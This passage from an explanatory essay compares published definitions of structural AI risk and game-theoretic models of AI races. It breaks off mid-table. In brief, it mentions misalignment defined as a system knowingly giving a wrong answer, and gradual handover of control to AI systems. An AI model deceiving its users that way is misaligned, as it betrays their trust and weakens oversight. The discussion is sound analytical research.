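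The borrowing also lost North's distinction between rules and players, and Uber's fatal crash in 2018 shows why that matters. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking, partly because they feared that an oversensitive system would compare badly with competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe all this as career and market pressure. In North's terms, the law on who pays for a crash is a rule, while Uber and its chief executive are players. Either could have removed some of the pressure on the engineers by promising not to judge the unit on smooth rides. Whether the company could have sustained that promise depends on its competitors and on the rules they all faced.

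The looser meaning is also less helpful with remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recognise that the shared norms and institutions they recommend need monitoring and credible punishment. Calvert and Greif put this problem at the centre of their definition, since a new rule changes behaviour only if people find it worth obeying. Signing a treaty against a dangerous military use of AI would change the formal rules, but not the structure in Calvert's sense if each government still expected the others to cheat.

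The single-actor test makes explanations that appeal to structure somewhat more disciplined. If one actor could remove a pressure without giving up too much, the explanation should include that actor's choice as well as the structure. The answer can differ between actors facing the same pressure. An engineer at Uber could do little about how the company judged the self-driving unit, but the chief executive could do a great deal, so the pressure that was structural for the engineer was partly the chief executive's decision.

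## How do the published definitions of structural AI risk differ?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "structure" so broadly that later writers could define structural risk in different ways. All their definitions include harm that AI causes without a culprit or a malfunction. They differ most in how they treat cases that also involve a culprit.

Suppose a language model, an AI system that generates text, lets anyone produce a thousand plausible news stories for what one used to cost. Swindlers use it to invent companies, and propagandists to invent witnesses. After a few years, readers have met so many fakes that they also doubt genuine reports, and many ignore a health ministry's warning about an epidemic. The swindlers wanted money and the propagandists wanted votes, but none of them intended to make people ignore the ministry. The example contains two harms, the deception of particular readers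 and the general loss of trust, and a definition can cover one without the other.

### Blame, prevention and timing

Dafoe returned to the idea in 2020 with the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. Dafoe thought it hard to blame any one person or group for these results, whether for negligence or malice. He also thought it hard to find one agent whose behaviour we could change to prevent them, or a moment just before the harm when someone could have stepped in.

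These points often occur together, but not always. In the synthetic-text case, we can blame every swindler for a fraud, but arresting one of them would barely change public trust. Because trust declines over years, there is also no last moment to rescue it. Dafoe's description therefore fits the loss of trust much better than the individual frauds. Dafoe still offered it as a perspective, as in the 2019 essay.

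Sometimes one actor could prevent a harm without being to blame for it. In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) imagine an AI harvest-forecasting service that predicts a 20 per cent fall in maize yields within five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. The loss would be only 2 per cent of world production, but the forecast could still drive up prices and lead growers to hoard, which would most hurt people who already struggle to afford food. The forecast is accurate and nobody has misused it. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggest that the service might share its forecasts only with appropriate users and on certain conditions. If that worked, one company could avert much of the harm, so the case does badly on the single-actor test unless a competitor would publish the same forecast.

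### Does a bad actor rule a risk out?

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues call the risks "systemic" and the way of studying them "structural". In their definition, systemic risks stem from neither accidents nor malicious use, and no individual can be held accountable for the broader harm. They illustrate this with Cambridge Analytica, which used AI to aim political messages at selected voters. Regulators and the public concentrated on the illegal sharing and use of personal data in the scandal, so other campaigns could still target voters in much the same way if they obtained their data lawfully. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues regard the effect of this wider practice on democracy as the structural problem.

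By that standard, the frauds in the synthetic-text case are misuse. The loss of trust counts as structural only to the extent that it comes from lawful uses, such as websites that publish machine-written articles to sell advertising. The standard is hard to apply here because suspicious readers can rarely say which texts made them suspicious.

*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler rule. A harm is structural if it comes from an AI system's interaction with the world, for example through rising unemployment, even though the system works as intended and its operator seeks no harm. The paper focuses mainly on dangerous characteristics of AI systems themselves, such as long-range planning, and the rule helps to set aside dangers that come from the operator or the surroundings.

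The rule is less helpful for other purposes. It classes a swindler's use of a text generator as misuse, but it assumes one system and one operator, so it doesn't clearly cover a loss of trust that thousands of operators, some of them honest, cause together. "As intended" is also ambiguous. Uber's car behaved as its engineers had configured it when it failed to brake, though they did not intend it to hit anyone. The crash was a structural harm if "as intended" refers to the configuration, and an accident if it refers to the result.

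### A way of looking or a kind of risk?

Clarke and Whittlestone avoid many of these difficulties by treating structure mainly as a perspective. They look for structural causes, meaning incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned people more likely to cause harm. The same event can be an accident or a crime and also have structural causes.

Two papers describe the loss of the space shuttle Challenger differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents it as an accident, in which engineers intended a routine launch and a problem with a seal led to seven deaths. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions it as a case of senior managers not taking low-level concerns seriously enough. Both descriptions can be true, and someone taking a structural perspective would also ask what the managers stood to gain by launching.

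Clarke and Whittlestone then name two categories, which correspond to the two directions of influence in the 2019 essay. "AI risks with structural causes" include Uber's crash and a future in which companies and armed forces gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise keep up with their rivals. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include nuclear war, if AI makes it more likely.

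Synthetic text appears in both categories. It can create an AI risk with a structural cause when researchers release a language model, or explain how to train one, because publication improves their reputation, and other people then use the model for mass misinformation. Cheap synthetic text also gives bad actors more reason to produce misinformation, which makes online information harder to trust and a joint response to a global crisis more difficult. Clarke and Whittlestone list this among the non-AI risks. They compare it to the Covid-19 pandemic, when a lack of sources that both political sides trusted may have made people more hesitant about vaccines and masks. They acknowledge that malice plays a part in both cases.

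We can look at any risk from a structural perspective, so we cannot use that perspective to work out how much of the danger from AI is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone say that the question makes sense only if "structural" refers to a category. They suggest asking instead how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it. Yet in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is structural, and in the next line recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer. Krueger's estimate still makes sense if it means that incentives are an important cause of most of this risk, but then much of that risk may also be accidental.

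### When an effect strengthens its own cause

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) uses "structural risks" for the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider social and technical system. These include chains of events, incentives and inequalities of power. In an approach similar to Clarke's, Kilian separates structural causes from AI-system causes. Commercial pressure to release an untested model is a structural cause, while a model that helps someone design a biological weapon is an AI-system cause. Kilian adds a third category, harmful feedback loops, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. In an AI race, for example, companies hurry because their competitors do. Governments then invest more for national security, which gives the companies further reason to hurry.

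One of Kilian's loops closely resembles the synthetic-text case. Distrust and easily available tools encourage bad actors to spread more disinformation, so trust falls. Governments respond with AI-generated messages, and trust may fall again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original fakes lower trust by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and that reactions to each lost point lower it by another half point. The total loss, 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, approaches 4 points. Half of it comes from the reactions, including those of well-meaning officials. If reactions to each lost point lowered trust by more than one further point, the decline would continue until something else stopped it. The loop's importance therefore depends on how strongly people react, and Kilian recommends simulations to study such interactions.

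Kilian names trust, power and incentives as the three main drivers of structural risk, whereas Clarke and Whittlestone define structural causes by incentives alone. Kilian's wider list better accounts for the synthetic-text case, because a reader may stop believing a health warning even if their incentives haven't changed. But it also makes the concept very broad. Kilian thinks most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and concedes that structural risk may be clearer when framed as a perspective.

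### Two definitions in one paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and co-authors including Dafoe, keeps misuse as one of its four areas of risk but splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving a confident answer that it "knows" to be wrong. A mistake occurs when the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.

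The DeepMind researchers give two definitions of structural risks. Their introduction describes harms that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. This is the single-actor test, with AI systems added to the possible actors. A later chapter describes harms that no human or AI intends, and whose causes extend over a long enough period that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The lack of intent separates structural risks from misuse and misalignment, and the long period separates them from mistakes.

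A slow race to neglect safety fits both definitions, but other cases fit only one:

- Hundreds of forgers deliberately flood the internet with fakes. If stopping any one of them would make no difference, the single-actor definition includes the harm. The no-intent definition excludes it, at least if the harm in question is the deception.
- Everyone comes to rely on the same AI assistant for moral decisions, and society's values stop developing. The DeepMind researchers list this as an example in the later chapter. But if one company runs the assistant and could change it, the single-actor definition may exclude it.
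- Several banks' trading systems react to one another's sales and crash a market within minutes. The single-actor definition can include this, but the later one cannot, because there is no long period in which to intervene.

Not everyone who uses the four areas applies the condition about time. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) applies the areas to AI systems that act through software tools and links structural risk to the large-scale replacement of human operators. Agents with similar training tend to act alike, and they act faster than people, without human participation. The paper calls these risks mostly theoretical so far. If they did materialise, the agents' speed would be part of the problem.

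Some of the DeepMind researchers' examples of structural risk also conflict with the condition about intent. They list surveillance that helps dictatorships last and deniable attacks, although dictators and attackers usually intend at least some of the harm. They also list the difficulty of knowing what to trust when most information is AI-generated, and the burden that misinformation places on democracies. But under misuse, they say that most publicly known cases involve manipulating information, and warn that bad actors could use cheaper persuasion to destabilise democracies. They can place AI-generated text under both structural risk and misuse because they group risks by the kind of remedy needed, and describe the areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

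### One case under seven definitions

The last column of the table covers the general loss of trust in the synthetic-text case. Individual frauds count as misuse under every definition that has a misuse category.

| Source | What makes a risk structural | Perspective or category | Does harmful intent exclude it? | Can it overlap with misuse and accidents? | Does the loss of trust count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
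| Dafoe, 2020 | Hard to find anyone to blame, a single agent to change or a late chance to intervene | Perspective | Only if one person's or group's malice explains the harm | Yes | Yes |
| Schim van der Loeff and colleagues | AI interacts with society, and no individual is accountable for the broader harm | A structural approach to a category of systemic risks | Yes | No | Only the part that comes from lawful use |
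| Clarke and Whittlestone | Incentives make harmful actions more likely | Perspective first, then two categories | No | Yes | Yes, in both categories |
| Matteucci and colleagues | The system works as intended and the operator seeks no harm | Category | Yes | No | Not where operators are bad actors |
| Kilian | AI interacts with trust, power and incentives, often in feedback loops | Both | No | Yes | Yes, as a feedback loop |
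| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, introduction | Changing one person or system would not have prevented the harm | An area of risk with open boundaries | No | Yes | Yes, if no single actor could have prevented it |
| The same paper, later chapter | Nobody intends the harm, and its cause works slowly | An area of risk with open boundaries | Yes | In mixed cases | Yes, unless someone intended the loss of trust |

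Two broader classifications handle the case differently again. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists risks to the integrity of information separately from "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", a heading that covers effects that build up gradually, for instance in employment and education. It sorts risks mainly by what they damage, whereas most of the definitions in the table sort them by cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses manipulative text under malicious use, but adds that the spread of such text could erode public trust at a systemic level.

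### What better wording would not settle

Most of these writers could probably agree that, in the synthetic-text case, the swindlers are to blame for their frauds and stopping one of them would not restore trust. They could still disagree about how much cheap text contributes to the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that getting a text to readers often costs more than producing it. If writing made up 20 per cent of a propaganda campaign's cost, a model that wrote everything for free would cut the total by only 20 per cent.

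So far, there is stronger evidence that AI-written propaganda can persuade people than that it has caused harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda shifted readers' agreement by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. But only around 1 per cent of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people had shared the material widely. These findings make a large effect on trust less likely for now, though they do not measure whether people have become more suspicious of genuine reports.

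The right remedy also depends on what caused any loss of trust. If a few large operations caused most of it, finding and stopping them might be enough, but if it came from thousands of small operators and many honest ones, governments and publishers would need a remedy that doesn't depend on identifying those responsible. They could, for example, attach verifiable records of origin to authentic material. A health ministry could then prove that a video was its own, however many fakes were circulating.

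Researchers also disagree about who should do this work. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues want new regulation, but they also want AI companies to set up ethics committees and carry out comprehensive risk assessments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from DeepMind, leaves structural risks out of scope. It explains that they form a much bigger category than the other risks it discusses, that each may need its own approach, and that a developer is poorly placed to address them because they often require new norms or institutions. What counts as a solution may also be a political question. The DeepMind researchers expect their technical work to help indirectly, since regulators can demand more of AI systems if developers know how to make the systems comply.

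These are reasons for a division of labour, and they do not imply that structural risks are small. The boundary is also hard to keep. The same researchers hope their paper will contribute to wider agreement on safety standards, to prevent competitive pressure from causing "a potential race to the bottom on safety". Such a race is a structural risk by the definition in their introduction.

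## Can structural risk be defined as a bad equilibrium?

The published definitions leave much to judgement, such as how hard it must be to find someone to blame. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, might supply a stricter definition. It uses payoffs, numbers that express how good an outcome is for a particular actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not attempt such a definition, but they end their essay by saying that structural risks are "also collective risks", so that even competitors stand to gain from dealing with them together. This suggests a definition: a technology poses a structural risk when it changes payoffs so that actors without malice end up in an equilibrium that all of them like less than another feasible outcome.

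### Two firms choose between Safe and Fast

Suppose two firms sell the same kind of product, and each must decide how to develop its next version. A firm that chooses Safe tests it thoroughly, and one that chooses Fast releases it early. If both choose Safe, each earns 4. If only one chooses Fast, it takes customers worth k from its rival, but if both do, these gains cancel out. Each firm that chooses Fast also creates a hazard that costs each of the two firms h, such as accidents that put customers off the whole industry.

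| Firm A, firm B | Payoffs to A and B | With k = 0.5, h = 1 | With k = 2, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Fast, Safe | 4 + k − h, 4 − k − h | 3.5, 2.5 | 5, 1 |
| Safe, Fast | 4 − k − h, 4 + k − h | 2.5, 3.5 | 1, 5 |
| Fast, Fast | 4 − 2h, 4 − 2h | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A firm that switches from Safe to Fast gains k and loses h, whatever its rival does. The gain k comes from winning customers if the rival is Safe, and from keeping them if the rival is Fast. Fast is therefore dominant, meaning better whatever the rival chooses, exactly when k exceeds h.

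When h is 1 and k is 0.5, both firms choose Safe and earn 4. Suppose new AI software lets customers compare and change suppliers instantly, which raises k to 2. Each firm then earns more by choosing Fast, so both choose it and earn 2. The managers want profit as before, and the software works as designed. Both firms would prefer to earn 4 again, but a firm that switched back to Safe on its own would earn only 1.

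If k had risen only from 0.5 to 0.9, the firms would have kept choosing Safe. But a technology can do harm without changing anyone's choice. If k is already 2 and a new technology raises h from 1 to 1.8, both firms keep choosing Fast and their payoffs fall from 2 to 0.4. The definition should therefore include technologies that make an existing bad equilibrium worse.

### The two conditions of a social dilemma

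Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, gave the general form of this problem for any number of players, N. Each player either cooperates or defects, which here means taking the option that is better for oneself and worse for the group. C(m) is the payoff to a cooperator when m players in total cooperate, and D(m) is the payoff to a defector. The players face a social dilemma if two inequalities hold:

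1. D(m) > C(m + 1), for every m from 0 to N − 1.
2. D(0) < C(N).

The first inequality means a player does better by defecting, however many of the others cooperate. The second means everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. If Safe is cooperation and Fast is defection, the two firms meet both conditions when k is 2 and h is 1. A firm that defects gets 5 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. But each firm gets only 2 if both defect, compared with 4 if both cooperate. A social dilemma with two players is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by confessing, although both would get shorter sentences if neither did.

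Both inequalities compare a player's payoff only with that same player's payoff in another outcome. Dawes preferred this to comparing one person's gains with another's losses, because it is hard to weigh a driver's convenience during a pollution alert against the discomfort of a cyclist who breathes the exhaust.

Dawes also distinguished payoffs such as money from utilities, which include everything a person cares about. People whose monetary payoffs form a social dilemma may still cooperate out of concern for others, conscience or respect for a norm. Suppose the managers of each firm count some fraction of their rival's losses as their own. With k at 2 and h at 1, choosing Fast raises a firm's payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 3, so managers who counted more than a third of that loss would choose Safe. The definition rules out malice but allows considerable indifference, for which someone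 might reasonably blame the managers.

### When trust would be enough

Sometimes a firm would choose Safe if it could count on its rival to do the same. The economist Amartya Sen called this the assurance problem in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). Hammond explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008) that Sen contrasted it with the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the assurance problem, a player does best to cooperate if all the others do, and to defect otherwise. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which everyone cooperates and one in which everyone defects.

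The two firms face an assurance problem if the hazard costs each of them h once, whether one or both are Fast, and h is larger than k. Suppose all Fast products share a flaw that would lead the government to close the whole industry, and let h be 3 and k be 2. If its rival is Safe, a firm earns 4 by being Safe and 3 by being Fast. If its rival is Fast, it earns −1 by being Safe and 1 by being Fast. Both firms prefer the equilibrium in which both are Safe, but a firm that doesn't trust its rival to be Safe will choose Fast.

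The firms can escape the original prisoner's dilemma only if someone changes their payoffs, for example with a fine of more than 1 for being Fast. In the assurance problem, they need only a good reason to trust each other. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives the example of a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to. Deposit insurance removes that reason to withdraw, up to the insured limit. Dasdan leaves open whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem.

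The proposed definition covers both, but a technology that creates an assurance problem makes the bad outcome possible, not inevitable. Whether the firms reach that outcome depends on what they expect each other to do, and the payoffs alone do not determine those expectations.

### What one firm's restraint achieves

The original Safe/Fast example does badly on the single-actor test. When both firms are Fast, the hazard lowers each firm's payoff by 2. If one switches to Safe, the hazard lowers each payoff by only 1. The firm that switches is worse off overall because it loses customers, but it halves the harm from the hazard. So one actor may be able to reduce the harm alone, even in a bad equilibrium.

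We need a further assumption to conclude that the risk would stay about the same. There might be many firms, so that one of ten equally hazardous firms could remove only a tenth of the hazard. The remaining Fast firm might also take over its rival's customers and sell twice as many untested products, which would return the hazard to 2. Or the firms' hazards might not be additive, as in the assurance version, where one Fast firm is as dangerous as two.

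Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows that incentives depend heavily on whether risks add up. Two players each decide whether to let an AI system start designing better successors, which in turn design better ones. A player who lets it start gains 1 and exposes both players to expected damage of r. If the damage from two such processes adds up, both players prefer going ahead together to holding back together when r is 1/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma when r is 3/4, and neither wants to start, whatever the other does, when r is 3/2.

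Conitzer then assumes that additional processes would add no further damage, because either every such process would be disastrous or none would. With r at 3/2, the players face an assurance problem. Conitzer compares them to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles are enough to burn the whole house down, so in this case one tenant giving up candles alone leaves the risk unchanged. But both would willingly give up candles if each trusted the other to do so.

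### Dasdan's conditions and unequal players

Dasdan uses Dawes's two inequalities as part of a test with five conditions for what Dasdan calls a "structural tragedy":

- Several actors decide independently.
- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
- Seeking an advantage is dominant.
- Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
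- Something makes an agreement hard to enforce, such as the lack of a common authority or the difficulty of checking what others do.

Dasdan proves that, when the third and fourth conditions hold, universal defection is the only equilibrium and is worse for everyone than universal cooperation. If the players are identical, both conditions must hold for a bad equilibrium to be the only one. Two proof-checking programs, Lean 4 and Dafny, verified these results. Determining whether a real industry has the payoffs the theorem requires still takes evidence.

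The reverse can fail when the players differ. Dasdan's counterexample can be restated with a bold firm and a cautious one. Each gets 3 if both are Safe and 1 if both are Fast. If only the bold firm is Fast, it gets 4 and the cautious firm gets nothing. If only the cautious firm is Fast, it gets 2 and the bold firm gets nothing. Fast is dominant for the bold firm. The cautious firm would rather be Safe if its rival were Safe, but it can see that the bold firm will be Fast, so it chooses Fast too.

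Both firms get a payoff of 1 in the only equilibrium, though both would prefer 3. Yet if the bold firm alone committed to Safe, the cautious firm would follow and the harm would disappear. A bad equilibrium can therefore depend almost entirely on one actor, even when nobody is malicious.

Dasdan also scores ten problems by how strongly each of the five conditions applies. Hockey helmets get 16, climate change 1,000 and the governance of very advanced AI 3,981. The scores are based on Dasdan's own ratings, not on measurements of how hard the problems are to solve, and each step up the rating scale multiplies a condition's value by ten. The score also rises with the amount everyone loses when cooperation fails, although Dasdan acknowledges that a larger loss can make cooperation easier to sustain.

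### Restraint in repeated play

Dasdan's analysis of repeated play explains why a larger loss can help. Suppose both firms stay Safe until somebody detects one of them being Fast, after which both are Fast for ever. A firm that cheats gains at once but risks losing the benefits of cooperation in every later round. Dasdan shows that this arrangement works exactly when, for every player,

G / v ≤ ψδ / (1 − δ).

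G is the gain from cheating once while the others cooperate, and v is how much better universal cooperation is than universal defection in each round. ψ is the probability that the others detect the cheating. δ is the players' patience, meaning how much the next round's payoffs matter to them compared with this round's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula assumes no false alarms and no other punishments.

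If k = 2 and h = 1, then G = 1 and v = 2. If the firms always detect cheating, they can sustain restraint when δ is at least one third. If they detect it only a quarter of the time, δ must be at least two thirds. A technology that made cheating easier to hide could therefore push the firms into the bad equilibrium even if k and h stayed the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) similarly find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in a model of two AI firms.

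Dawes warned against generalizing from repeated two-player games, where each player knows who defected and can respond directly. In a large group, defectors may be anonymous, and one member's response has little effect on any particular person.

### Which alternatives are feasible?

The proposed definition compares the equilibrium with "another feasible outcome", but an outcome can be feasible without being an equilibrium. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, two firms could both choose Safe, but each would have a reason to switch. If the alternative outcome also had to be an equilibrium, the definition would exclude this case, which is its most obvious example.

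The choice of definition can greatly change how common these dilemmas appear to be. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models two agents who can stay where they are or explore a distant site. Dilemmas in which both agents would do better at an alternative outcome are nearly universal under two looser definitions, but rare under a strict one that requires the alternative to be a stable equilibrium too.

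Outside enforcement can make an unstable outcome feasible, but Dawes observed that rewards or policing can cost more than a group gains from cooperation. In the Safe/Fast example, each firm would gain 2 from a regulator that made both choose Safe. If each had to pay 3 for the regulator, both would be better off in the bad equilibrium.

### Winners and mistaken players

The definition also excludes an outcome if even one actor prefers it. Suppose that firm A can take customers worth 5 by being Fast, while firm B can take only 2, and that h is still 1. Fast is dominant for both. When both are Fast, A takes a net 3 from B and each loses 2 to the hazard, so A ends up with 5 and B with −1. A prefers this to the 4 it would get if both were Safe, so the outcome is not Pareto-inferior, even though the firms' combined earnings have fallen from 8 to 4. Most of the strict dilemmas in *Competitive exploration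 in structured environments* are conflicts of interest of this kind.

Dasdan considers this objection in the case of AI, where a company or state that expects to win might welcome a race. Dasdan replies that nobody knows in advance who will win, that a catastrophe would also harm the winner, and that a lead might not last. If each firm in the example thinks it has an even chance of being firm A, it expects an average of 2 from a race and prefers the certain 4. But a firm that puts its chance of being A above five in six prefers to race. Both firms may be that confident, although at least one must be overestimating its chances.

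Mistakes about payoffs are another problem for the definition. Suppose k is really 0.5, but both firms believe it is 2. They both choose Fast and get 2 each. This is not an equilibrium under the real payoffs, because either firm could get 2.5 by switching to Safe alone. The definition therefore excludes the case, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look for technologies that make a competition appear winner-take-all. The generals of 1914 made a comparable mistake when they overestimated the advantage of attacking first.

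Firms may also underestimate the hazard. If k is 2 and h is actually 1, but both firms believe h is zero, they are in a prisoner's dilemma but see nothing wrong with the result. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise stress that states act on how harmful they think a loss of control over AI would be, regardless of the actual harm.

We could improve the definition by using the actors' beliefs to predict what they will do, and the real payoffs to judge the result. But the definition would then include cases that need a different remedy. Firms that overestimate k need only better information, because a firm that learns the true value will choose Safe whatever its rival does.

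### When the harm falls on outsiders

When k is 2 and h is 1, two Fast firms lose 4 between them because of the hazard. Suppose the public bears that loss instead. Each firm then earns 4 when both are Fast, the same as when both are Safe. The outcome is not Pareto-inferior for the firms, so it does not count as structural risk under the definition, even though the public is worse off by 4.

The firms also have less reason to be careful. They chose Fast only if k exceeded h when the hazard fell on them, but now they choose it whenever k is above zero. The threat of a future race won't restrain them either, because v is zero, so they lose nothing if cooperation breaks down. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account.

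Counting everyone the outcome affects, including people who make no choice in the game, solves this problem only if the firms lose nothing by moving to both Safe. In that case, both Fast is Pareto-inferior, because both Safe is better for the public and no worse for the firms. But suppose that skipping the tests also saves each firm 0.1. Each firm then earns 4.1 when both are Fast, and would lose 0.1 if both moved to Safe. Both Fast is no longer Pareto-inferior to both Safe, even though the public loses 4 while the firms together gain only 0.2. To call this a bad outcome, we have to weigh one group's losses against another's gains, which is the comparison that Dawes avoided.

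Ignoring outsiders can also make an outcome look worse than it is. Dasdan's main example is a market in which new technology makes workers more productive. Each firm can shorten working hours at the same pay, or keep the hours and produce more. If all firms produce more, their market shares stay the same, their operating costs are higher than if they had cut hours, and their workers get no extra leisure. Dasdan gives conditions under which this is the only equilibrium, and it is worse for both firms and workers. But total revenue is fixed in the model, so if every firm produces 50 per cent more, the price of each unit falls by a third. Dasdan does not include buyers, and says that the result therefore does not establish a loss of total welfare.

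A bad equilibrium is therefore a clear example of structural risk but too narrow to define it. A broader definition could keep the requirement that an actor who holds back alone ends up worse off, and count the gains and losses of everyone affected. This definition would cover harm to outsiders and races that have a winner, but people who weigh those gains and losses differently would disagree about which outcomes were harmful. Remedies would also face more opposition. Firms that are all losing from a race have a reason to welcome a rule that stops it, while firms that shift the harm onto the public may have a reason to lobby against one.

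## What do models and experiments on AI races show?

The Safe/Fast game has only two firms, and each makes one decision. A real AI race may involve several firms that compete for years and react to one another. Researchers have built models with some of these features since 2013, and experiments published in 2026 had people and language models play a simple AI race. In most of the models, competition can lead sensible firms to take more risk than they would choose together. The models' results differ on whether more competitors, better information or greater danger makes the problem worse.

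### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by being careless. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and carelessness gains a team little.

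Suppose that µ is 1, that each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and that no team knows its own skill or any rival's. Two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams will each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. Information can also add to the danger. If µ is 2 instead, two teams without any information about skill take full precautions. But the chance of disaster is 33 per cent if each team knows its own skill, and 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's.

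Adding teams can make this race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With that limited knowledge, only the less skilled teams take risks, and adding teams makes a team with little skill less likely to win.

The result about information is also less general than it looked. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. In their model, races are safer when all rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

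### Why more firms can mean more danger

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which delays it but lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

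A simple contest helps explain this. Suppose that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm without rivals wins however slowly it goes. If one of two equal firms goes 1 per cent faster, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 50.25 per cent, a relative gain of 0.5 per cent. For one of ten equal firms, the same increase in speed brings a relative gain of about 0.9 per cent. The more rivals a firm has, the greater its relative gain from moving resources from safety to speed. As in the Safe/Fast game, these gains cancel out if every firm does the same.

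Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gains 10 if all goes well, and that every firm loses 15 if doom occurs, whoever causes it. At a 30 per cent risk of doom, reaching AGI is worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 to the winner. If more competition raises the risk to 50 per cent, that value falls to 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. A firm that could prevent AGI by stopping would then stop. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 7.5, so it still prefers to win. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

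This may be why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Restricting computing power in such an industry might therefore increase the risk.

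In an earlier model, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) found that the danger arises once there are two competitors, and that adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria. Such a race does badly on the single-actor test because changing that one player could change what everyone does.

### When two firms would rather race

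In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is a hazard, meaning a probability of disaster per unit of time, only while the frontier is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

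A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose that the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. They can pace, which means advancing together at speed g and never crossing the threshold, or they can race for ever. With time measured in years, each option is worth the following multiple of a firm's current yearly profit:

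- Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm earns next year's profits only if no disaster happens before then. Racing is worth more than pacing when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that the firms give up by pacing.

If α − β = 0.1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.2, pacing is worth 6.67. Racing is worth 8.33 when the hazard is 0.02 and 5.56 when it is 0.08. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.05.

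Fudenberg and Koh then ask which behaviour can be an equilibrium if each firm responds only to the current state of the race. They find three regions:

| Hazard λ | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
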